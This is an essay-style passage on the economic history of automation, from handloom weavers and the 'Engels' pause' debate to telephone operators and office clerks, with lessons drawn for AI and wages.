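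The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's paper, attributes the collapse to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. There were too few looms to cause it. In 1820 the best looms were about as fast as a good hand weaver but ran for longer hours. Even if each loom did the work of two weavers, the 2,400 looms in use in 1813 could have done the work of only about 2 percent of hand weavers, and the 14,150 in use in 1820 about 12 percent. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* (2025) says a single loom could outproduce 10 to 20 hand weavers. If that had been true in 1820, the looms could have done the work of at least 140,000 weavers, yet the number of weavers was still rising.

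The power loom explains the weaving margin even less well. The margin fell from 10.9 shillings in 1796–1800 to 5.0 shillings in 1806–10, when factories had hardly any power looms. It then doubled in 1811–15, as the number of power looms was growing.

Harley attributes the early fall in pay partly to the ease of entering the trade. High pay drew in people from other traditional work until weavers were no longer scarce. Another 56,000 became weavers between 1806 and 1820, after pay had begun to fall, which suggests that weaker demand was not the only problem. Weavers also worked longer to make up for lower piece rates. By most accounts they had worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they worked six days of 14 to 16 hours. The extra cloth must have pushed prices down further.

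The wartime blockades made this worse for a time, causing much of the low margin of 1806–10. The margin recovered because European markets reopened. The second boom ended soon after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 24 in 1817.

Harley blames this second fall on the end of the exceptional demand and on the deflation that followed Britain's return to the gold standard. Deflation lowers wages and prices together, so it can explain part of the fall in money wages, but it can't directly explain why those wages bought less. Deflation could still have hurt weavers by depressing trade. The return of soldiers and sailors to civilian work may also have lowered wages. The economist David Ricardo described this effect in 1821, though he didn't mention weavers.

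The margin was higher in 1816–20 than in 1806–10, but Wood's pay figures fall steadily. This may be because Wood averaged many kinds of weaver while Harley followed one kind of cloth. Manufacturers may also have kept more of the margin after the war. These differences affect when historians think the golden age ended. Acemoglu and Johnson put its end at about 1800, and Allen at 1817.

### The looms take over

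The power loom became decisive in the 1820s. Richard Roberts patented improvements in 1822 that raised its effective speed to about 76 picks a minute, just above the roughly 70 that a mill needed to compete with cheap weavers in Allen's model. If the model is right, the collapse in weavers' pay delayed the loom's adoption by several years, because slow looms were no longer profitable once hand weaving became cheap. The number of factory weavers grew from 15,000 in 1823 to 75,000 in 1833. Looms reached 100 picks a minute by 1836 and 130 after 1842. Their share of cotton cloth woven rose from about 5 percent in 1815 to 95 percent in 1845.

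Handloom weavers' pay fell further, to 75 pence a week in 1830, but their number stayed at about 240,000 until 1831. It then dropped to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. Pay had been falling for about a quarter of a century before the number of weavers began to fall. Allen finds that by the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

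It is puzzling that so many handloom weavers stayed in the trade, because by 1820 factory workers earned 124 pence a week, a quarter more than they did. The historian David Landes thought that weavers refused to give up their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this may be part of the answer, but stress that factories were not growing fast enough to take them all and preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers* summarises a bleaker account by the historian E. P. Thompson, in which the trade died out because weavers died, some early because of poverty, and no one replaced them. Liberal historians dispute this.

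Buyers gained from cheaper weaving. Between 1816–20 and 1826–30 the inflation-adjusted price of a standard piece of calico fell from 16.7 to 9.8 shillings. A smaller weaving margin accounts for 3.4 shillings of the fall and cheaper yarn for the rest. Acemoglu and Johnson say that successful entrepreneurs made huge profits from the new machines, though they acknowledge that no complete series on profits exists. Some owners certainly became rich, but the weaving margin fell by 43 percent in ten years, so most of the saving in weaving must have gone to buyers.

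### Ricardo's change of mind

Ricardo, a member of Parliament and the leading economist of his time, had long believed that machinery benefited everyone, apart from the temporary trouble of moving to a new job. He reasoned that if a machine made four times as many stockings with the same labour, but people bought only twice as many, some stocking workers would lose their jobs. Their employer would still have the capital that had paid them, however, and would use it to hire people to make something else. Workers would also gain because the things they bought would become cheaper. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

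He withdrew this opinion in 1821, in a new chapter for the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His example there is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities. He uses £13,000 of it to pay the next year's wages and lives on the other £2,000, which is his profit.

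One year the employer has half of his workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce necessities worth the same amount. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, he still has £20,000 of capital, but only £5,500 of it is available for wages, so he can now employ fewer than half as many workers. With the machine, they only have to produce £7,500 a year to replace their wages and give him the same profit, so he is no worse off.

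Ricardo explained that he had been wrong to assume that whenever the income of owners rose, the country's total output would rise too. The number of workers the country could support depended on total output. He concluded that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo also offered reassurances in the chapter, arguing that new machines usually appear gradually and are funded from new savings rather than from money that already pays wages. Cheaper goods also let capitalists save more and eventually hire more. He opposed any attempt to discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad, where it would employ no British workers. He also observed that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises" in price, which is close to Allen's argument about the loom.

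His friend the economist J. R. McCulloch was dismayed. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) traces his reply to an 1821 article in which he argued that displaced workers would find work again because production would expand. The first part of the weavers' story fits McCulloch's view quite well, since cheaper yarn created much new work, though often for different people in different places.

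Why Ricardo changed his mind is uncertain, but Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably responding to events. In 1819 he joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief while handloom weavers were protesting against their low pay. That August, troops broke up a large demonstration for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Many of those who protested that year were angry about weavers' pay. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that the economist John Barton persuaded him. Barton argued in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, but Ricardo rejected the argument at the time.

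Ricardo's letters and notes suggest that other economists influenced him more directly. Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, by the economist Piero Sraffa, shows that Ricardo was still telling McCulloch in 1820, after Peterloo, that machinery never reduced the demand for labour. That autumn he wrote detailed notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, which quoted Barton, and began to move towards the new view. In one note he asked whether replacing men with horses would not greatly reduce the demand for labour. The diarist J. L. Mallet recorded that Ricardo told him the chapter originated in an objection Mallet made at a dinner around 1820. By March 1821 Malthus knew that Ricardo had changed his mind.

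Ricardo certainly knew about the weavers' distress, and it could still have influenced him, but it does not appear in the surviving evidence of his thinking. His example also differs from how the weavers first became poor. In it, workers lose their jobs because the money for their wages has gone into a machine, whereas weavers' pay had halved before mill owners had invested much in power looms.

### Lost independence and the ban on unions

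E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes a change in power as well as in pay. From about 1800, larger employers increasingly replaced small masters in the home industries, and most weavers became wage earners with insecure work. Thompson also describes a political bargain between landowners, who feared rebellion after the French Revolution, and manufacturers, who wanted to stop workers from combining to demand higher wages. The Combination Acts, which banned unions, suited both. Parliament also abandoned old laws on apprenticeship, wages and working conditions.

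In a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Thompson describes a family weaving at home, where the work "did not prevent conversation or singing" and everyone could at least eat together. Entering a mill meant giving up control of one's own time and becoming a servant. Thompson also reprints an address by a Manchester cotton spinner during a strike in 1818. The spinner said the large employers had agreed not to hire anyone who had left his last employer without being discharged. This is a striker's account and concerns spinning mills, but it shows how little a legal right to leave could help a worker.

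The end of the apprenticeship laws may have mattered most to weavers' pay, because such laws could have limited the number of newcomers. But probably no rule could have kept people out of a trade they could learn quickly and practise in a barn. The effect of the union ban is also hard to judge. Weavers' pay kept falling after Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, but by then the power loom was spreading.

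### Acemoglu and Johnson's lesson for AI

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from the weavers' experience that new machines raise wages only if they also create new tasks or lead to more hiring in related work, and that workers get a share of the gains only if they have enough bargaining power to claim it. They worry that AI will mostly replace people and help employers monitor those who remain. They think AI would be more likely to raise pay if firms instead developed it to give workers better information for solving problems and making decisions.

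The boom years support the point about related work. Machines made yarn cheap, which made weavers more valuable because nobody could yet weave by machine. The decline from about 1800 to 1820 supports a different conclusion, which Acemoglu and Johnson give less attention. Weavers lost most of their gains to competition from other weavers, because almost anyone could learn the trade. People whose work becomes more valuable because AI has made a neighbouring task cheap could lose their advantage in the same way if newcomers can learn the work quickly, even if AI never does it.

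The years after 1820 fit Acemoglu and Johnson's account much better. Power looms destroyed far more weaving jobs than the factories created, and spinning, the industry most closely tied to weaving, already relied on machines. New kinds of work appeared on a large scale only with the railways, from the 1830s, and became widespread only after about 1850, too late for most people who had taken up weaving during the boom.

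## Wages and profits across the British economy, 1770 to 1860

Most British workers never worked in the cotton industry, so national figures are a better guide to how workers did on average than the ruin of the handloom weavers. Those figures suggest that workers gained little from the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen, who also wrote the power loom study, named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described workers living in misery while industrialists grew rich. The name has become popular in arguments about AI, but economic historians disagree about when the pause happened, what caused it and whether the owners of capital gained at workers' expense.

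### Output, pay and profits

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen considers 1800 to 1830 the heart of the pause, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year and the real wage did not grow.

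He also estimated how workers, landowners and the owners of capital divided the national income. He multiplied average earnings by the number of workers and average rent by the area of farmland, and counted the rest of the national income as profit. Workers' share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while capital owners' share rose from about 20 percent to over 40. The profit rate, or annual profit as a percentage of the value of capital, doubled from roughly 10 percent to more than 20.

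This is compatible with Harley's finding that cotton spinners earned no excess profit, since their returns were close to Allen's national rate around 1800. Even firms in fierce competition can earn a high return on capital if the whole economy is short of it, because nobody can quickly add more.

### Allen's explanation

Suppose a factory has 100 workers running 100 machines, and a better method then lets each worker run two. The factory can't produce more until someone builds another 100 machines. In the meantime it needs only half of its workers, so they are in a weak position to ask for more pay, while the owner can earn more from each machine. Once there are 200 machines, workers are scarce again and their pay rises.

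Allen's model applies this reasoning to the whole country. Better technology lets one worker do the work of more than one, so there is less capital for each "effective" worker. How much this affects wages and profits depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that goes with a one percent change in their relative price. Allen puts it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810, so when capital per effective worker falls by 1 percent, the return on capital rises by about 5 percent relative to the pay of an effective worker. One reason the elasticity was so low is that much of the investment went into housing and infrastructure for growing towns, and each new job needed a roughly fixed amount of both.

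The country could build the missing capital only out of savings. Household budgets from the period indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that landowners and capitalists did all the saving:

investment = (0.138 × land's share + 0.196 × capital's share) × national income

Capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and landowners about a seventh. Applying these rates to Allen's income shares gives investment of 7.6 percent of national income in 1800 and 9.3 percent in 1840. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity, because the country would then have saved too little to use the new technology.

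In Allen's account, the pause ended because high profits paid for so much new capital that by the middle of the century the stock had caught up with the technology. From then on capital grew as fast as effective labour, and wages rose with output per worker. He thinks the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, in 1846 and the arrival of cheap American grain after 1870 helped but were not decisive, since his model reproduces the turning point without them.

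He set the model's parameters to match output growth and the income shares of 1770 and 1860, but not the timing of the change in between, so the model's match with that timing is some evidence for his explanation. However, he derived the low elasticity from the shift in income shares between those two dates. If he measured that shift wrongly, at least part of what the model explains did not happen.

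### The worker's shopping basket

Workers' wages can buy more of the goods they make without buying more overall. A cloth worker might earn 100 pence a week and spend 60 on food, 15 on rent, 10 on cloth and 15 on other things. A better machine then doubles his output, competition halves the price of cloth, and food and rent become 10 percent more expensive.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth he makes in a week | 15 yards | 30 yards |
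| Price of a yard | 10 pence | 5 pence |
| Employer's sales | 150 pence | 150 pence |
| Weekly wage | 100 pence | 100 pence |
| Product wage | 10 yards | 20 yards |
| Cost of the same weekly shopping | 100 pence | 102.5 pence |
| Real wage (before = 100) | 100 | 97.6 |

The product wage has doubled, but the real wage has fallen slightly. Cheaper cloth saves the worker 5 pence, while food and rent cost him 7.5 pence more. Even if food and rent prices had stayed the same, halving the price of cloth would have raised his real wage by only about 5 percent, because he spends so little on cloth.

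The worker's output of cloth doubled while his real wage stagnated, but the employer did not keep the difference, because he paid out two-thirds of his sales in wages both before and after. The gain went to people who bought a lot of cloth, and the worker's extra spending went to those who sold food and let houses.

### Crafts's reply

In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argues that something similar happened in Britain as a whole. Allen calculated profits by subtracting wages adjusted for the cost of living from output adjusted for its own prices, so any rise in living costs relative to the price of British output was counted as profit. A correct labour share requires the product wage, which is the wage adjusted for the price of output. Crafts could calculate it because Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had published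 annual figures for British output and its price level in 2015.

The table uses figures from the 2020 working version of his paper. Output and wages are indexed to 100 in 1770. The two estimates of labour's share are equal in 1800 because Crafts started from Allen's figure for that year.

| Year | Output per worker | Real wage | Product wage | Labour's share, Crafts | Labour's share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
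| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 | 61% | 50% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% | 49% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% | 44% |

By 1840 the product wage had nearly kept up with output per worker, and labour's share of income was about where it had been in 1770. Capital's share rose from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, while land's share fell from 22 to 9 percent. On these figures, industrialists gained mainly at the expense of landowners. The profit rate rose from 10 to 17 percent, and nearly all of the increase came before 1810.

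Crafts also corrects the two most quoted numbers. On the sources that Allen used, output per worker rose by 39 percent, not 46 percent. The 12 percent rise in real wages comes from an older index, and Allen's own index gives 18 percent. Real wages still grew much less than output per worker, but the gap was smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

Between 1800 and 1830 the product wage rose 19 percent, but the real wage rose only 5 percent. Crafts attributes the difference to changes in relative prices, since exports such as cotton cloth were quickly getting cheaper. The price of British exports fell by 44 percent relative to the price of imports from 1801 to 1840, which benefited foreign customers. Landowners also did well for a time. The rent of an acre, measured against the price of British output, rose by 1.6 percent a year from 1800 to 1830, almost three times as fast as the product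 wage.

Allen had anticipated part of the objection. He repeated the calculation in money values, which avoids the choice of price index, and still found that labour's share fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. He and Crafts therefore also disagree about how much Britain's total income grew in money terms. Crafts also collected other evidence that supports his view. Matthews, Feinstein and Odling-Smee, in a standard work on British growth, put labour's share at 58 percent in 1856. Allen himself, in a 2019 study of incomes by social class, found 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

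Some historians doubt that real wages lagged much. Between 1780 and 1840 they grew by 46.5 percent on Gregory Clark's estimates, and by 35 percent on those of Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) in *Unreal wages?*. Humphries and Weisdorf used the pay of workers hired by the year, because a daily wage does not show how many days someone worked. Their series may be better for comparing incomes, but incomes can rise because people work more days, without any rise in daily pay. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Allen's. Allen argues that Clark's price index is worse than his own in some respects, and that even Clark's figures show a pause in real wage growth, though a milder one.

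### Population growth

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, explain slow wage growth without any shift of income towards profits. Their main data are Clark's series for the real wages of unskilled building workers and estimates of England's population. They regard these as two of the best-measured series for such a long period, and they use no series for total output.

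They reason that because land is limited, each additional worker adds less than the one before, so a growing population pushes wages down unless productivity rises. They measured the strength of this effect from the Black Death of 1348, which killed about a third of the population and made the surviving workers scarce. They then treated later wage changes that population and other inputs could not explain as productivity growth, which came to about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

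Their estimates imply that before 1760 a 1 percent increase in population lowered wages by about 0.7 percent. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, which put strong downward pressure on wages. This pressure weakened as coal replaced energy sources that needed land, such as firewood and animal feed. By 1860 a 1 percent increase in population lowered wages by only about 0.45 percent.

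Crafts and Mills (2021), in *Considering the counterfactual*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They estimate that England's population could grow by 0.4 percent a year before 1760 without reducing real wages, and by 1.5 percent afterwards. It grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates that such growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent in earlier times, so he considers workers' 12 percent rise a good outcome.

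Allen's model partly supports this view. When he removed population growth from it, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to build homes and workplaces for so many new people. But the population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages rose anyway, so he thinks population growth held wages down only while capital was short. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the change to production no longer depending so heavily on land.

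The wage data give different dates for the pause in wage growth. Builders' real wages stagnated in the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800, just when Allen's average wage stopped growing. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore place the pause mainly in the late eighteenth century, when Crafts also finds a fall in labour's share. In Allen's figures, however, wages grew faster than output per worker between 1760 and 1800. Builders are a single occupation and may not represent workers in general. Bouscasse and colleagues also did not measure total profits, so they show that population growth could have caused the pause but cannot rule out that capital gained as well.

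### The pause in the argument about AI

Writers who expect a repeat usually rely on Allen's version. In the Fortune article *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it*, Eva Roytburg (2026) suggests that the pause "may be happening again". Analysts at Bank of America had found that recent US productivity gains were going into profits while labour's share of GDP fell. But Roytburg also reports that productivity began to surge around the time of the pandemic, years before ChatGPT, so the trend is weak evidence about AI's effects. *The pause before the gale*, an essay in James Pethokoukis's newsletter, predicts a milder version, "an Engels' Pause in a minor key", in which many workers' wages lag behind productivity until AI has spread through the economy and the gains are widely shared.

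*Position* (2026), which proposes taxes on AI use, attributes the original pause to workers' lack of bargaining power and cites Allen. Bargaining power may well have mattered, as Acemoglu and Johnson argue, but Allen's model of the pause does not include it. In his model, each worker earns what an additional worker would add to output, and wages stagnate because capital is scarce. His results are therefore poor support for strengthening workers' bargaining position.

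*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (Atkinson, 2025) uses Crafts's paper to reject the idea that capitalists captured most of the gains, and the evidence on labour's share supports this. Atkinson also claims that British workers did not wait fifty years for higher wages, but Crafts's figures hardly support that. Real wages were only 12 percent higher in 1820 than in 1770, a rise of about 0.2 percent a year.

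The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes Crafts's judgement that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that raises productivity while labour's share falls sharply. The magazine attributes the high cost of food to war and grain tariffs, and concludes that politicians rather than machines were to blame. Expensive food was probably part of the explanation, but population growth would have held wages down even under better policies. The average also hides differences in how people fared. Crafts notes that while the weavers' trade collapsed, lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.

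Crafts rejects the parallel mainly because productivity grew slowly. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 percent of workers. Steam power added just 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Because Britain did not experience rapid automation across the whole economy, the period is poor evidence that such automation will either impoverish workers or be harmless. The Economist accepts that a real repeat is possible, and suggests that the first signs would be growth in US GDP per person above 2.5 percent a year, weak real wages and a jump in corporate profits.

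Labour's share and real wages can move differently, though both sides also tend to treat the share as a measure of how well workers are doing. In Crafts's figures, the share held steady while real wages barely grew. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that in a competitive economy automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share, if the share is initially high.

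*恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will the Engels pause recur?"), by the economists Li Jia and Zhang Dandan (Caixin, 2026), compares AI with Allen's model. Computing power, electricity and infrastructure are scarce now, as capital was then, and their owners are the first to earn high returns. Modern financial markets can raise money much faster than nineteenth-century mill owners could, so the shortage may not last for decades. But wages recovered in Allen's model because new capital needed workers to use it, and AI can replace workers as well as assist them. If firms mainly use AI to do existing tasks more cheaply, building more data centres may not raise the demand for labour as building more factories did.

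## Telephone operators and office clerks in the twentieth century

National averages don't show what happens to people when a machine takes over most of their occupation. Telephone operators and office clerks are a closer comparison for AI than weavers because they handled information. Dial telephones replaced most local operators in American cities from the 1920s, and computers later took over much of the clerks' routine work.

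### The switchboard and the dial

In the early twentieth century, operators connected telephone calls by plugging wires into sockets at a neighbourhood switchboard. Almost all were young women. In 1920, about 4 percent of the nearly 3 million young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so a larger share of women did the job at some point, about one in seven of the white, American-born women born around 1900, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Most operators worked for AT&T, which dominated the telephone business and was the country's largest employer.

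Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the circuit was complete. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but AT&T expected to need up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities.

Automatic switching dates from 1889, yet AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last exchange, on an island off California, in 1978. In a companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Manual switchboards worked well in small towns, but the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. There are 4,950 possible connections among 100 subscribers and about 50 million among 10,000. As a city grew, each operator had more positions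 to learn and more operators handled each call. Dial service reached smaller places as the equipment improved or the towns grew.

Switching was also tied to many other tasks. Before each conversion the company spent two or three years getting regulators' approval, replacing customers' telephones and drawing up new numbers and directories. About a third of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The Depression slowed conversions in the late 1930s, and limits on copper use stopped them during the Second World War.

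### The operators who lost their jobs

The long delay is useful to researchers because similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from AT&T's archives and about 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

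To find out what happened to individual operators, they had to follow women from one ten-yearly census to the next, even though most women changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees from FamilySearch, a website where people attach census records to their ancestors. They traced about 27,000 operators and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not switched. Only about a sixth of the 1920 operators could be traced, so they gave more weight to traced women of the kinds the method tended to miss.

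Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be telephone company operators. The effect was largest for women who were over 25 at the start, many of whom had made a career of the job. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those of comparable operators elsewhere.

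Very few displaced operators went to work on the private switchboards of hotels, hospitals and large firms, although the number of operators there grew from under 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940. Older operators were more likely to move to another town. These findings probably understate the immediate harm, because a census every ten years misses spells of unemployment in between. A year after being displaced, 18 of the 78 operators in a government survey were back at the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries. Many had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less than before.

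### The young women who came after them

Conversion cut the number of young operators in a city by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately, yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. The table shows how each occupation's share of employed young, white, American-born women changed after conversion, in percentage points. Feigenbaum and Gross focus on this group because AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

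| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Women in their early twenties often found office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they held was about 2 percent lower than it would have been without dial telephones.

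Their overall employment rate barely changed, with an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points, but the margin of error is large. The switch removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, including those not in work, and the data cannot quite rule out an overall employment loss of that size. The evidence on pay is weaker still, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear drop in pay, but could not rule out one of 10 percent.

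They conclude that employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have worked at a switchboard. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea that automation encourages firms to create new tasks, although the evidence is indirect because a census records people's occupations rather than the tasks they did. However, young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, and the adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men.

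The young women who came after the operators were luckier than the daughters of hand spinners in rural Suffolk, because offices and restaurants in their own towns were hiring. They may also have had an advantage over other women, since employers reserved many of these jobs for white applicants.

### The price of a call

Feigenbaum and Gross report that customers' telephone rates usually rose when a city switched to dial. AT&T, normally a city's only telephone company, needed regulators' approval to raise rates and justified the increases by the cost of the new equipment. Service improved only slightly. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

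AT&T had no rivals like the new mills that forced prices down towards the new cost in cotton spinning. But its higher rates do not prove that it kept the saving as profit. It adopted the dial mainly to stop costs from growing as fast as the network, so rates might have risen even more with manual switching. Feigenbaum and Gross rely on newspaper reports from the time of conversion rather than a long series of prices, and they do not estimate AT&T's profits. Operators clearly lost and subscribers did not gain at first, but it is unclear who received the rest of the saving.

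### How Autor and Thompson measure expertise

Many of the young women who might have been operators became typists, whose work computers later took over. Autor and Thompson classify every task in the 1977 official description of typists as routine, meaning it follows rules a programmer could write down. Other clerks did a mixture of routine and non-routine work, and how they fared depended on which of the two required more expertise.

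Autor and Thompson measure expertise by vocabulary. Specialists invent words for things that they discuss often and other people rarely do. "Elasticity" saves two economists a long explanation, but it does not help someone who has never heard it. A word therefore counts as expert if it is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one field. The formula is:

expertise of a word = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ of its frequency per million words + 4)

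The frequency comes from a guide based on 60,000 samples of school and college reading, adjusted so that words confined to a few subjects count as rarer. "Colour" scores 39 and "luminance" 69.5, and the difference of about 30 points means "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson average the scores of the words in each task, then average the tasks in each job. They also correct for words such as "mop" that are rare in print but that every child knows.

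They tracked how jobs changed by matching tasks in 1977 and 2018 job descriptions by meaning, using software that represents each sentence as a set of numbers. They counted unmatched 1977 tasks as removed and unmatched 2018 tasks as added. File clerks, for example, lost 13 percent of their tasks, including punching data onto cards. The lost tasks had an expertise of −1.55, measured in standard deviations from the average job, compared with 0.22 for the whole job. Removing them raised the job's expertise by 0.13 × (0.22 + 1.55), or 0.23. But the job also gained simple tasks, such as entering file numbers into a computer, which lowered its expertise by 0.28, so overall it hardly changed.

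The measure is a reasonably good guide to pay. A job one standard deviation more expert than another paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and about 36 percent more in 2018. But dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much, because dental assistants' job descriptions contain more specialised words. Executives score too low because their descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans". The measure is therefore more reliable for tracking change within an occupation than for comparing occupations.

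### Why the same machine raised one clerk's pay and lowered another's

In Autor and Thompson's model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and one person must be able to do them all. Someone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round. The hardest task that people still do therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

This is why computers raised the pay of accounting clerks, whose remaining work still took expertise, and lowered the pay of inventory clerks, whose remaining work many more people could do. The table uses Autor and Thompson's figures, adjusted for inflation. The comparison with average pay and the total hourly pay are approximate calculations from those figures.

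| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Calculating prices, compiling inventories |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, weighing, stocking |
| Hourly pay, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07 → $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 → $12.43 (−13%) |
| Pay compared with the average worker's | Up about 10% | Down about 30% |
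| Number of clerks | 1.62 million → 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million → 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Total pay of all clerks for one hour | $21 million → $20 million | $8 million → $18 million |

The gain for accounting clerks looks smaller when compared with the rise of about a quarter in the average American worker's real hourly pay over the same period. Employers paid slightly less in total for accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, although the economy was much larger. The clerks who remained did fairly well, but the occupation's share of national income had fallen a lot.

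Easier entry can hardly explain all the growth in the number of inventory clerks. If lower pay alone had led employers to hire 175 percent more of them, each 1 percent fall in pay would have had to increase hiring by about 7 percent, an implausibly large response. Demand for people to count and move stock must have grown for other reasons too.

It is also unclear whether individual clerks gained or lost. Average pay can rise because employers raise the pay of existing staff or because they replace them with better-qualified people. Autor and Thompson find signs of both in their wider sample but cannot say how much each contributed. Their study does not cover the price of bookkeeping, so it does not show how much of the saving went to customers.

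### How well the rule holds

The pattern holds on average across the 303 occupations that Autor and Thompson studied, but it predicts poorly what happened in any single one. Changes in expertise alone explain only about 4 percent of the differences in pay changes between occupations. The number of tasks matters separately. Occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks paid about 3 percent more and employed about 14 percent more people than similar ones, whereas those that became more expert paid more but employed fewer.

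Pay could have affected the content of jobs rather than the other way round, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how expert each job would have become if machines had taken all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Relative to similar occupations, pay rose in jobs predicted to need more expertise and fell in those predicted to need less. This is good evidence that pay depends on which tasks machines take, because the predictions use only what jobs looked like beforehand.

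The evidence on employment is less convincing. In the stricter test, Autor and Thompson find the expected effect on the number of jobs only after excluding four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators. They acknowledge that these occupations contradict their model, in which machines always leave some work for people.

The operators' history suggests that the rule may describe a stage in automation instead of its final result. Dialling automated the simplest part of the job, and the calls that remained needed more training and experience. White, American-born women under 26 made up 68 percent of telephone company operators in 1920 but only 28 percent in 1940, partly because AT&T no longer needed many beginners. This is what the rule would predict, although there are no figures on whether the remaining operators' pay rose. Machines later took over most of the remaining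 work, and by 2018 the occupation had nearly disappeared.

### What the rule predicts for knowledge work

The same AI system could raise pay in one job and lower it in another. Suppose it takes over six of the ten hours an analyst spends on a market report. If those hours went on tabulating data and formatting charts, the analyst still has to design the study and judge the results. Few people can do that, so pay should rise. If the AI system instead does the analysis and leaves a person to check names and links, far more people can do the remaining work, and pay should fall. Translators who now correct machine output may be in this second position.

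In the model, an occupation's pay keeps rising as machines take over its easier tasks, then drops suddenly when they take the last task that requires expertise, because anyone can then do the work. Machines eventually devalued handloom weaving in this way. Higher pay for people who use AI today is therefore poor evidence that they will still be better off when it improves.

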